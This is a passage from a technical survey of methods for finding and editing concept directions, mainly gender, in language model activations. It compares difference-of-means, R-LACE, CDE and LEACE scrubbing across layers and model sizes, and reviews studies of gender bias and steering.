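The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution Q differs from another, P:

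KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t that could come next. The measure is large when a token is likely under P but very unlikely under Q. It isn't symmetric, so Fabien added the divergence in both directions. If P_A is the model's prediction for A and P_patched its prediction after patching, CDE looks for the d that minimizes

Σ [KL(P_A‖P_patched) + KL(P_patched‖P_A)]

over all pairs. The first term penalizes the patched model for making a likely token too unlikely, and the second for making an unlikely token too likely. Using the whole distribution gives the training process more information than following one word. It also means that nobody has to specify a telling word for every sentence.

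CDE took about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with a few hours for the original R-LACE implementation. Fabien described his CDE code as unoptimized. CDE also did slightly better than R-LACE on the gender tests, and it generalized fairly well to harder English sentences and to French.

This comparison favours CDE, because he trained it for patching and then scored it on patching. He therefore ran a second test in which he removed each direction by setting the component along it to the median. He then measured how much of the difference between the model's answers to A and B disappeared. CDE again scored best. But an edit that made GPT-J's output useless would probably also score perfectly, because the model would give the same useless answer to both sentences.

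To look for such damage, he tested the gender directions on two unrelated tasks. In one, the model had to complete sentences such as "A state which is Republican is said to be" with "red" or "blue". In the other, it had to finish a statement of fact after reading five true or five false ones. At layer 7, the R-LACE gender direction affected these tasks slightly more than the CDE direction did. In a reply to a reader, Fabien cautioned that this might be a fluke and said he would give the comparison less emphasis. R-LACE had given different results across runs, while CDE was much more consistent, and R-LACE was so slow that he hadn't been able to experiment with it much.

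CDE depends heavily on matched pairs, while a difference of means needs labels but not matched pairs. Fabien also tried to train a direction in GPT-2 without matched pairs, using sentence openings such as "She forgot", after which the model strongly prefers "her" to "his". He trained the direction so that removing it would close this gap without changing the model's predictions on unrelated text. The direction was never close to the one from CDE, and it was worse at closing the gap on new sentences, even though it was trained to close it. He thought the loss provided too little information and rewarded directions that gave some answers extreme probabilities.

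### Where the difference of means fits in

Fabien's original comparison on GPT-J didn't include the difference of means. He added it in follow-up experiments on gender across models of different sizes. In a comment on those results, he called the difference of means "pretty close to RLACE".

"Close" could mean that the two directions had a high cosine similarity or that they had similar success rates. The wording slightly favours the first reading, since he calls a direction close, but the context favours the second, because his comment explains the labels in a comparison of how well the methods worked. He gives no number for either. The documentation for CounterGen, his software library for editing models, doesn't resolve the question, since the methods it lists for finding directions are INLP, R-LACE and one based on a small neural network, but not the difference of means.

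If the directions nearly coincide, they should have similar success rates, because nearly identical patches should have nearly identical effects. But similar success rates don't show that the directions nearly coincide, since two quite different directions can reach the same score, especially when scores are capped at 1.

The equal-means theorem is a reason to expect a small angle, because a single R-LACE direction that fully erases gender from a set of activations must be δ or −δ. Fabien also found that at layer 7 of GPT-J, directions closer in angle to the CDE direction tended to work better. But R-LACE's results varied between runs, while δ is always the same for the same texts, so R-LACE's direction is unlikely to have been equally close to δ every time.

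Both readings support using the difference of means as a baseline. Either it did roughly as well as R-LACE on Fabien's gender tests, or it was similar enough that it should have. But the comment gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large the remaining difference was, or whether it was the same for easy and hard sentences.

### What patching can and cannot show

A high success rate shows that changing an activation's component along a direction is enough to change the model's output as expected on the test sentences. This is stronger evidence than a classifier's accuracy, because the success rate depends on how the model uses the activation.

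A low success rate is harder to interpret. If the two sentences also differ in other ways, patching one component can't reproduce the output for A, even if the direction captures the concept perfectly. For concepts without clean pairs, the success rate is only a lower bound on how good the direction is. Fabien tried to allow for this by rejecting a direction only when it failed on pairs that he thought differed only in the concept.

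A direction can also score well on patching even if it represents more than the concept. Suppose a model stored gender and age along the same direction. Patching "her" into a sentence about "him" could still work perfectly, because both sentences would imply the same age. But a researcher who used that direction to erase gender would also erase age. The problem gets worse as more directions are patched. Replacing all 4,096 dimensions at every position turns B's activations into A's, which gives a success rate of 1 without revealing anything about gender. Fabien's controls with politics and facts can detect side effects, but only on those two topics.

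Another limitation is that success on the test sentences does not guarantee success on others. The model may compute something else that happens to give the right answers on the test sentences, so Fabien also tested the directions on sentences unlike the training data. For complex concepts, he also checked that a direction worked only in the middle layers. If a direction works at the first or last layer, patching has probably just swapped one token for another.

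A direction can even pass the test when the model doesn't normally use it for the concept at all. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when a patch combines two components:

- A disconnected component, which varies with the concept but has no effect on the output.
- A dormant component, which doesn't normally vary with the concept but would change the output if something moved it to an unusual value.

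For example, suppose that A and B differ by 2 along the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the later layers, and are equal along the second, which does. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 moves B's activation by (1, 1). The difference along the disconnected first coordinate determines the size of this shift, but the output changes because the activation moves along the dormant second coordinate. The patch may produce the expected answer even though the model never uses the second coordinate to represent the concept. The paper shows that the same illusion can occur in larger subspaces, so testing more dimensions at once doesn't solve the problem.

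The difference of means avoids this problem. In the example, δ is (2, 0), so patching along it leaves the second coordinate unchanged and correctly has no effect. More generally, a component whose average is the same in both groups contributes nothing to δ, apart from sampling error. CDE, however, will use a dormant component if that makes the patched output more similar to the target. The same concern applies to distributed alignment search, a related method that also trains directions on patching results. It can make a model produce arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs, and correcting for this reduces its advantage over other methods.

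### A different result on web text

Fabien later added a note to his GPT-J post saying he had become less enthusiastic about CDE, the method he had designed to find the directions a model uses. One reason was a new experiment on OpenWebText, a large collection of text from web pages, in which he created pairs automatically by swapping pronouns and names. On this data CDE worked much less well and fell behind ablation with the difference of means, which still worked reasonably well.

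The note includes no figures and leaves unclear whether he retrained CDE on the new pairs or tested the direction he already had. If he tested the old direction, the simplest explanation is overfitting. Five sentence patterns cover few of the ways English expresses gender, so CDE could have found a direction that worked only for similar sentences. It could also have used a dormant component of the kind described above.

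If he retrained it, the quality of the pairs may be the reason. Automatic swapping makes mistakes. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her book" but to "him" in "saw her", and a new name can bring associations with age or nationality. Most words in ordinary text also have little to do with gender, so the predictions for A and B are often nearly identical and give CDE little to learn from. A difference of means is less affected by both problems, because averaging over many texts tends to cancel out unsystematic errors and the calculation doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

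The result is also consistent with the guarantee in EleutherAI's *diff in means* that adding δ moves every useful linear predictor in the right direction. CDE lacks that guarantee but has a larger effect on the sentences in its training set. It is therefore preferable only if those sentences resemble the text where the researcher wants to use the direction.

Fabien's comparison is a short note about one concept, but it is a good reason to include the difference of means in any test of a trained direction, and to run that test on ordinary text as well as hand-written sentences.

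## How results vary with layer and model size

A direction that works at one layer may fail at another, or at the same relative depth in a larger model. A sweep over layers can measure whether a classifier can detect the concept in the activations, whether editing the activations changes the output, and whether a direction from one layer still works at another. A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee good results on the others.

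### Gender in a six-layer model

Arora (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Probes*, compared reading gender from activations with editing it in Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. Given prompts of the form "[name] walked because", the model predicts "he" or "she". At each layer and token, Arora trained a logistic regression to read the name's gender. Arora also used distributed alignment search to train a direction for patching, then counted how often patching from a prompt with a name of the other gender reversed the model's choice of pronoun.

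| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name: classifier accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name: pronoun reversed | 98% | 100% | 98% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| "because": classifier accuracy | 88% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "because": pronoun reversed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 98% | 98% |

The classifier can detect gender at the word "because" from the first layer, but patching at that word has almost no effect before layer 4. At the name, the classifier detects gender perfectly through the last layer, but patching stops working after layer 3.

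The likely explanation is that the model moves gender information from the name to "because" at around layers 3 and 4. It does this through attention, the part of each layer that lets one token's vector draw on the vectors of earlier tokens. If a researcher edits the faint trace of gender at "because" before this transfer, later layers still copy the original gender from the unedited name. After the transfer, the name's activation still contains gender but no longer affects the pronoun. Editing either token at layer 3 does not reliably reverse the pronoun, which would make sense if the transfer were half finished.

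The classifier's scores probably overstate how well it detects gender. Only 47 male and 10 female names were single tokens in this model, and Arora used them in both the training and test prompts, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing individual names. The patching direction is also trained. Because training optimizes it for this swap, δ would probably fail wherever the trained direction fails, though the experiment is small, with 100 training pairs and 50 test pairs.

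### Why an early direction can have no effect

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector added at one layer can affect the model's output in two ways. The vector remains in the sum until the end, where the model multiplies the final activation by its output matrix to score each possible next token. It may also change what later layers add to the stream.

The direct effect is easy to calculate if one ignores the normalization before the output matrix. Let w_she and w_he be the vectors that score the two pronouns. Adding au to the activation changes the score of "she" relative to "he" by

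a (w_she − w_he)·u

Suppose the vector in brackets, the she-he direction, is (0, 2). Adding δ = (3, 1) raises the relative score by 2, which multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by about 7.4. If δ at an earlier layer is (3, 0), adding it there has no direct effect on the odds, even if the two groups are almost as far apart and just as easy to classify. The edit then works only if a later layer changes the second coordinate in response to the first.

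Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, turned this idea into a way of predicting which layers will respond to steering. It uses the logit lens, an older technique that applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Billa's measure is the share of prompts for which the correct next token then gets the highest score:

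A(ℓ) = (number of prompts whose correct token ranks first at layer ℓ) / (number of prompts)

The study's steering vectors are differences of means. For each set of prompts, Billa chose one target answer, such as "9" for arithmetic problems, and used the prompts with that answer as group 1 and the rest as group 0. At every layer, Billa added δ to the activations of the group 0 prompts and recorded how much the probability of the target token rose.

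In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, A was zero for all five main sets of prompts from layer 0 to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering followed the same pattern and had almost no effect at layer 13, the middle of the model. A logistic regression, however, was more than 93% accurate at every layer.

That 93% is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's description suggests that the classifier separated target from non-target prompts, and those groups were very unequal in size. Always guessing "non-target" would be right for 88% of the arithmetic prompts and 99% of the analogies. Choosing a layer by classifier accuracy also didn't always fail, since it gave 87% of the best steering effect for arithmetic, though only 1% for completing sequences such as the months of the year. Arora's experiment used equal numbers of male and female prompts, so it shows more clearly that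 a concept can be readable without affecting the model's output.

Editing an early layer can disturb the output without moving it towards the intended word. Billa also nudged activations in random directions and measured how much the output scores changed. In each of the five sets of prompts, steering tended to work least well in the layers where random nudges had the largest effects, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.99.

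Billa describes a concept as nonlinearly encoded at a layer if a small neural network can detect it there but the logit lens can't. A low value of A doesn't show that the encoding is nonlinear, because it rules out only one linear map, the model's own output matrix. A direction can also steer the model without closely matching that matrix. When Fabien tested gender directions in the middle of GPT-J, the she-he direction failed but the R-LACE direction worked relatively well, presumably because later layers translated the R-LACE direction into a choice of words.

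### Why a late direction may only swap words

Close to the output, the direct effect dominates. Adding the she-he direction after the last layer makes "she" more likely in any sentence, without changing the information the model has already computed about the people in the text. Fabien found that patching or erasing along the she-he direction did work at the last layer of GPT-J on simple sentences, as expected for a direction built from the output vectors of the two words.

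In one demonstration of such a swap, Billa added δ at layer 13 of the 16-layer model OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, with prompts whose answer is "Paris" as group 1 and prompts whose answer is "London" as group 0. Given "The British government is based in", the model continued with "Paris, and the French government is based in Paris." The first word changed, but the rest of the sentence is consistent with the model continuing from the word "Paris" rather than representing the British government as based there. The same method had no effect at layer 8.

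Billa's scoring favours late layers because it counts only the probability of the next token. Always steering at the next-to-last layer achieved 79% to 100% of the best possible effect across the five sets of prompts. Choosing the layer with the highest A achieved at least 99.6%, but only after Billa excluded the final layer. For geography, A was highest at the final layer, where steering achieved 0.1% of the best effect. Most of the advantage over the middle layer therefore comes from steering late, and the logit lens adds a smaller improvement.

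For behaviours that involve more than one word, the best layers can be earlier. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which also has 16 layers, Billa subtracted a direction for refusing harmful requests and found strong effects from layer 8 onwards. In Fabien's experiments, a direction separating prompts full of true statements from prompts full of false ones generalized to unseen examples only when he took it from the middle of the network.

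### How the direction changes between layers

The residual stream also explains why neighbouring layers tend to have similar directions. Because each layer only adds to the activation, the difference of means after layer ℓ + 1 is

δ_{ℓ+1} = δ_ℓ + (mean output of layer ℓ + 1 for group 1 − mean output for group 0)

A layer changes the difference of means, δ, by the difference between the average vectors it adds to the two groups' activations. If this change is short compared with δ, the direction turns only slightly. If it is as long as δ and at right angles to it, the direction turns by 45° in that one layer.

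Fabien described the gender direction in GPT-J as seeming to "evolve continuously" through the network. In a comment on another forum post, a member of the project estimated that the directions that best encode a concept probably turn by a small angle at each layer, so that directions 15 layers apart (about half the depth of GPT-J) have a cosine similarity below 0.5. δ may turn at a different rate from these best directions.

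A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. If the direction kept turning the same way, it would need to turn 4° per layer to reach that angle over 15 layers. If each turn were instead at right angles to all the earlier ones, the cosine similarities would multiply. Each layer would then need to turn the direction by about 17°, a cosine similarity of 0.955, since 0.955 to the power of 15 is about 0.5.

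In both cases, neighbouring directions look almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.955, but even small differences matter for erasure. If these are the similarities between the δ vectors of neighbouring layers, erasing the previous layer's direction would leave 7% of the gap between the group means in the first case and 30% in the second. Erasing a direction from 15 layers away would leave at least 87%. A small angle matters much less for steering, because adding a vector at 17° to δ still gives 95% of the intended movement along δ.

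The direction can also change abruptly between layers. Fabien later found that larger models can have regions where the direction that controls the output is fairly stable, separated by transitions where it changes radically. He didn't explain the transitions, but they may occur where attention brings in gender from another token. In Arora's small model, the success rate of patching at "because" rose from 10% to 98% between layers 3 and 4, so a large part of the usable signal must arrive there at once. A new signal vector much longer than the existing one would turn δ abruptly.

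### Gender directions in models of different sizes

A reader who had just trained a suite of models with 19 million to 13 billion parameters suggested that Fabien repeat the GPT-J experiments on them. He then compared the methods across model sizes and summarized the results in a reply. The summary doesn't name the models, so he may not have used the whole suite, and he may have used others. All the tests were on gender. He expressed layers as a fraction of each model's depth to compare models with different numbers of layers.

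He saw no clear trend in what he had tried, and thought larger benchmarks might reveal one. The she-he direction worked slightly better on average in smaller models. This fits his reading of the GPT-J results, which was that much of the relevant computation in a large model happens at right angles to the she-he direction. On that reading, the model does more than refine its guess that the next word is "she" along one constant direction. A smaller model may do less of this computation at right angles, so that its internal gender direction stays closer to the output vectors.

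His earlier comparison of GPT-J with GPT-2, which has about a quarter as many parameters, is consistent with this. The probe direction worked better in GPT-2 than in GPT-J. So did the direction in which a small change to the activation most favours "she" over "he". In GPT-2, that direction came close to R-LACE but generalized less well. However, the models also differ in depth and width, so size may not be the reason.

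Fabien was surprised that directions in small models carried over to French just as well as those in large models. One might expect a small model to store English and French gender separately. But the patching score may hide a difference, because it is relative to each model's own predictions. A small model with only a weak preference between two French words can score as well as a large model with a strong one, as long as the patch covers most of the small distance between the small model's own predictions.

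Model size seems to matter more for harder concepts. Fabien's trained patching method, CDE, performed about equally well on gender in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but it worked less well in GPT-2 than in GPT-J on recognizing that a prompt is full of false facts. No way of computing the direction will help if the model barely represents the concept.

### Steering effects in five Pythia models

Billa ran a more systematic comparison on Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. The comparison used 23 concepts, each with two possible answers (such as Europe or Asia, or solid or liquid) and similar numbers of prompts for both answers.

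| Pythia model | Mean of highest A | Concepts with highest A above 0.1 | Mean rise in target probability | Rank correlation between A and the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 5 of 23 | 1.1 points | 0.42 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 6 of 23 | 3.8 points | 0.71 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 7 of 23 | 2.2 points | 0.68 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 9 of 23 | 3.0 points | 0.86 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 9 of 23 | 3.7 points | 0.86 |

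The third column counts concepts that pass a threshold on the logit lens measure. Billa calls these concepts steerable, although the threshold does not test whether steering works, and reports that their number grows with model size and levels off at 2.8 billion parameters. The measured effect of steering, by contrast, more than tripled between the two smallest models, fell at 1 billion parameters and had only just returned to its earlier level at 6.9 billion. On this evidence, more concepts align with the output matrix in larger models, but steering with a difference-of-means vector is no more effective on average in models above 410 million parameters than at that size.

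The correlation between A and steering is between 0.86 and 0.91 across five models from several families, but many concepts score close to zero on both measures, which raises the correlation. Among concepts with A above 0.1, it falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stays above 0.8 in Qwen-7B, Llama-8B and Qwen-1.5B. Model size alone can't explain this difference, since Qwen-1.5B is smaller than both models with the weaker correlations.

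The ranking of concepts carries over between models. A in Qwen-1.5B correlated at 0.85 with the steering effects in Llama-8B, so researchers can use a small model to choose which concepts to try in a large one. They still have to find the best layer in the large model.

Gender is a difficult case for this method. In Gemma-2-2B it had the highest A of all 25 two-answer concepts, at 0.495. But if half the prompts call for "he" and half for "she", a model that always ranks "she" first scores 0.5, so the result could reflect only that the sentence calls for a pronoun. The paper also gives two different steering effects for gender, 15.1 percentage points in a table and 1.2 points in the discussion, without reconciling them. Billa attributes the smaller effect to limited room for improvement because "she" starts at a probability of about 40%, but that leaves room for an increase of about 60 points.

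### Erasing a concept at every layer

A concept erased at one layer can reappear in later layers. The edit removes what a linear predictor can use, but a transformer layer is nonlinear and may convert the remaining information back into a linearly readable form. If the edit covers only some tokens, attention can also copy the concept from the unedited ones.

*Concept scrubbing*, which *LEACE* introduced, therefore erases the concept at every layer in turn:

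1. Run the texts up to the input of the first layer and fit an eraser to those activations.
2. Apply the eraser, then run the first layer on the edited activations.
3. Fit a new eraser to the activations that result, apply it and run the next layer.
4. Repeat until the last layer.

The order matters because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers. If a researcher computed every δ from the unedited model and then removed them all at once, the edits at earlier layers would change the direction of the gap at layer 10, so removing the original δ there would leave part of the gap.

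Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, used scrubbing to study how two speech-to-text transformers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, rebuild information about a speaker's gender. They erased this information with LEACE at each layer, then trained one linear classifier on the layer's erased input and another on its output.

The classifiers on the erased inputs performed close to chance, as the theory predicts. In the early layers, however, the classifiers on the outputs recovered gender almost entirely, so a single layer was enough to undo the erasure. A nonlinear classifier could still detect gender in the erased inputs, so the layer could have used information that the erasure left behind. Recovery weakened with depth, and the last two layers didn't recover gender at all.

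In the unedited Wav2Vec2, gender was about equally readable in every layer from 10 to 21, although these layers differed greatly in how well they could rebuild it. To explain the difference, Krishnan and colleagues examined individual time steps of the recordings. In the last four layers of the models trained for transcription, gender was concentrated in the first and last time steps and almost absent from the middle. In Wav2Vec2's final layer, a classifier trained on one end also worked on the other, so the two ends share a direction. In the early layers, gender was present throughout the recording, so the next layer could rebuild it from many time steps.

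Scrubbing barely affected Wav2Vec2's transcripts. Its word error rate rose from 2.76% to 2.77% on audiobooks and from 23.96% to 24.18% on a second set of recordings. HuBERT's rose more, from 2.07% to 2.90% on audiobooks, a substantial relative increase of 40%. The experiment had no control with random directions, so the extra errors could come from the edits themselves or from the loss of gender information. Transcription also has little need for the speaker's gender, whereas a language model needs gender to choose pronouns. The rebuilding is therefore more likely than the small loss of accuracy to carry over to text models.

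Results from a single layer can be hard to interpret. In BERT, for example, erasing part of speech with LEACE had the largest effect at layer 11, but linear classifiers read part of speech best at earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues took this as a sign that the concept has its causal effect mainly in layer 11. But erasing it at earlier layers could also have had little effect because later layers rebuilt it, whereas the model has almost no layers after layer 11 that could do so.

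The part-of-speech result from *LEACE* for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA also came from scrubbing. The table adds results for the other models and sizes, with prediction error again in bits per byte.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions erased | Part of speech scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 |
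| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |

The damage grows slightly with model size in LLaMA but goes up and down in Pythia. The difference between the two families is larger than any effect of size. Three of the four Pythia models end up worse than a predictor that uses only word frequencies, which scores 2.66 on their data. These three models have largely stopped working, so their exact error is a poor measure of how much they rely on grammar.

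### What to sweep before choosing a layer

Computing δ at every layer takes little more compute than computing it at one, because a single run per text produces all the activations. Editing takes more, because each combination of layer and strength requires a separate run for every prompt. With 32 layers, five strengths and 100 test prompts, this comes to 16,000 short runs, which is manageable for most models that researchers can run themselves. Testing a few widely spaced layers may not be enough, because the effect in Arora's model went from 10% to 98% between neighbouring layers.

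A researcher who wants to rely on one layer should vary the following:

- **Layer and token position together.** The same layer can respond at one token and be inert at another. At each combination, compare the read-out accuracy with the effect of an edit.
- **Strength, against a random direction of the same length.** A weak edit may miss a real effect, and a strong one may change the output by damaging the model. Unrelated prompts show how much damage it does.
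- **The layer that supplies the direction and the layer that receives it.** Cosine similarities between layers are a cheap first check. To see how much of a low value is sampling error, compute δ twice at the same layer from two halves of the texts.
- **The layer where a new classifier looks for the concept.** After erasing at one layer, train a fresh classifier at every later layer. If the concept returns, scrub the later layers too, refitting δ each time.
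- **The kind of output.** Include words that played no part in building the direction, especially if the best layer is near the end.
- **The model.** Repeat the sweep in at least one other size and one other family before making a claim about language models in general.

The researcher should choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its score on another. The highest of 32 noisy scores is likely to be high partly by luck, and scoring the chosen layer on new prompts removes that bias.

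## Gender bias tests in recent language models

In the note he later added to his GPT-J post, Fabien also reported that ablating the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on gender bias benchmarks. This is surprising at first, because a model that can't tell women from men would seem to have no basis for stereotyping them. He doesn't name the benchmarks or give scores, so it's unclear whether the edit failed on most of them or only a few. Later studies of newer models give figures, but their results depend heavily on what each study counts as bias.

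### Directions built from the model's own answers

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, compared the difference of means with their own weighted version of it in eight chat and instruction models of 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. They later published the work as *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, but the figures here come from the earlier version.

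Their prompts asked the model which gender a sentence described. ChatGPT had written the sentences using words that people associate with one gender, and for half of them the researchers replaced explicitly gendered terms with neutral ones. They started the answer for the model, with a phrase such as "The gender described is", and scored the next token:

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

The female words included "she", "woman" and "feminine", and the male list was similar. Prompts with s above 0.05 formed the female group, those below −0.05 formed the male group, and the rest counted as neutral. The model's own answers therefore replace human labels. The baseline is δ for these two groups at the final token. The weighted version takes three steps:

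1. Subtract the mean activation of the neutral prompts, o, from every activation.
2. Average the results within each gender, giving more weight to prompts with stronger scores. For the female group this gives v_F = Σ sᵢ(xᵢ − o) / Σ sᵢ, and the male group gives v_M in the same way.
3. Scale both averages to length one and subtract: v = v_F/‖v_F‖ − v_M/‖v_M‖.

Without the scaling in step 3, the neutral prompts would have no effect, because o would cancel in the subtraction. The scaling ensures that the female and male means lie on opposite sides of the neutral point, which δ doesn't guarantee. For example, if the neutral mean is at (0, 0), the female mean at (4, 3) and the male mean at (0, 2), then δ = (4, 1) and the male mean has a read-out of 0.49, on the female side of neutral. The scaled version points along (0.8, −0.4) and gives the male mean a read-out of −0.89. Something similar may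 have happened in Qwen-7B, where δ gave some prompts that the model associated with men a read-out on the female side.

To choose a layer, Cyberey and colleagues used a separate set of prompts and found those whose read-out had the wrong sign, meaning positive for a male answer or negative for a female one. They summed s² over these prompts, divided by the total number of prompts and took the square root, so a mistake on a strongly gendered prompt counts more than one on a nearly neutral prompt. They picked the layer with the lowest result, excluding the last 5% of layers.

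They then erased the component along each direction at its chosen layer for every token and measured bias as the root mean square of s. In the table, r is the correlation between the read-outs and s before the edit.

| Model | Layer, δ | Layer, weighted | r, δ | r, weighted | Bias, unedited | Bias after erasing δ | Bias after erasing weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 29 | 37 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
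| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 30 | 27 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 35 | 37 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 19 | 19 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 26 | 29 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 37 | 37 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 29 | 27 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

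Averaged over the eight models, the plain baseline δ lowered the bias score from 0.57 to 0.28, and the weighted version lowered it to 0.18. The baseline did slightly better than the weighted version in Ministral, equally well in Qwen-1.8B, and almost as well in Granite and Mistral-Nemo. It did much worse in Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where it removed only 8% of the score.

The two methods used different layers in six of the models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the direction. In the other two models, they used the same layer and their final scores differ by at most 0.03. The choice of layer may therefore explain part of the weighted version's advantage, though in Llama-3.1-8B the layers are adjacent and the scores still differ by 0.28.

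The researchers also used plain erasure, which pushes every prompt towards one gender if zero isn't near the midpoint between the groups. Centred erasure with δ might have narrowed the gap, but the comparison doesn't include it. Centring wouldn't change r, though, so it can't explain why δ's read-outs followed Qwen-7B's answers less closely.

The value of r is only a loose indicator of how well the edit will work, although Cyberey and colleagues suggest it is a good one. The weighted direction has an r of 0.98 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, but it leaves a bias of 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo.

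### Does the edit reduce stereotyping?

The bias score in the table measures how strongly the model favors either gender, whether or not the text justifies it. If a sentence is about "a woman" and the model answers "female", the answer is correct but still raises the score. An edit that made the model unable to recognize gender, or stopped it from answering with gendered words, would lower the score. The table is therefore good evidence that the directions affect how the model reports gender, and weaker evidence about stereotypes.

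Two further tests measure something closer to stereotyping. Both used the weighted direction, and their published results come from Qwen-1.8B, where δ had done as well as the weighted direction on the original task. In the first test, the model filled in the missing pronoun in 1,200 sentences, such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. After the edit, neutral pronouns were the most likely on average, and male and female pronouns had similar, lower probabilities. In one version, the researchers first recentred the activations on the average of the new sentences, which suggests that the zero point from one dataset may not suit another.

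In the second test, the model had to name the job of a person with a given first name in a given industry. Before the edit, the largest differences between feminine and masculine names were for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. The edit substantially reduced the difference for most common job titles. Neither the question nor the expected answer contains a pronoun, so this is the best evidence in the paper that a gender direction also contributes to some stereotyped behaviour.

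### First names and a gender direction

If the direction controls stereotyping, a name's position along it should predict how the model treats people with that name. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, tested this in four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers adapted the word-pair method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, using nine pairs and leaving out "Mary" and "John" because they planned to study names. For each word, they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences, added copies with the word swapped for its partner, and averaged the word's vectors over all 6,000 contexts. They took the first principal component of the differences within pairs as the gender direction. If those differences were parallel, this component would point in the same direction as δ for the same pairs. But it explained only 32% to 42%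 of the variation in the differences, so a typical difference had a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 with it. For random word pairs, the first component explained 18%.

As a check, An and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether each of 470 first names was more common among women or men. Logistic regression was 66% to 77% accurate on the full vectors and 68% to 81% accurate on the read-out alone, which is a single number. The read-out did about as well as the full vector except in Mistral-7B, where accuracy fell from 74% to 68%.

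They then compared each name's read-out with the share of people with that name who are female in US Social Security data, and with the probability the model gave to "female" when asked about the name.

| Correlation between | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real share of women and the model's answer | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Real share of women and the read-out | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Read-out and the model's answer | 0.60 | 0.42 |

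The models' answers follow the real statistics much more closely than the read-outs do. The models must therefore have information about the gender of names that this direction misses, at least where the researchers read it. In a linear fit, the read-out accounts for about 35% of the variation in Llama's answers and 18% in Mistral's.

Some information about occupation reaches the gender direction. Mentioning that a person was a nurse moved the name's vector towards the female end, and mentioning that the person was a comedian moved it towards the male end. The models' answers about gender shifted the same way. In three of the four models, names with a clear gender shifted less than ambiguous ones such as "Jody".

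The last experiment returned to the biographies used in the occupation tests on stored vectors. An and colleagues inserted each of the 470 names into the same 270 biographies per occupation and asked the model for the person's job, which took over 3.5 million prompts per model. For each occupation, they measured two correlations:

- **Bias in the output:** how a name's femininity correlates with how often the model identifies the occupation correctly.
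- **Link to the direction:** how the name's read-out correlates with the probability of the correct occupation.

| Occupation, Llama-3.1-8B | Bias in the output | Link to the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Surgeon | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Across all 28 occupations, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral, but there were large exceptions. Llama recognized nurses much more reliably when they had feminine names, but the read-out barely predicted this. For professors, the read-out predicted a bias towards masculine names that hardly appeared in the output.

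An and colleagues didn't edit the direction, so the correlations don't show that it causes the bias. Besides gender, names differ in how common they are, how many tokens they have and which famous people share them, and these differences also affect model outputs. A direction computed from the names themselves might have predicted the bias better than one computed from word pairs.

### Hiring decisions

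*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the clearest success for editing. It compares how often models recommended an interview when given real IT résumés that differed only in the candidate's apparent race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate kept the difference in recommendation rates small in simple prompts, but it rose to as much as 12% when the prompt described the company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates. All the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gender differences were generally smaller than the racial ones.

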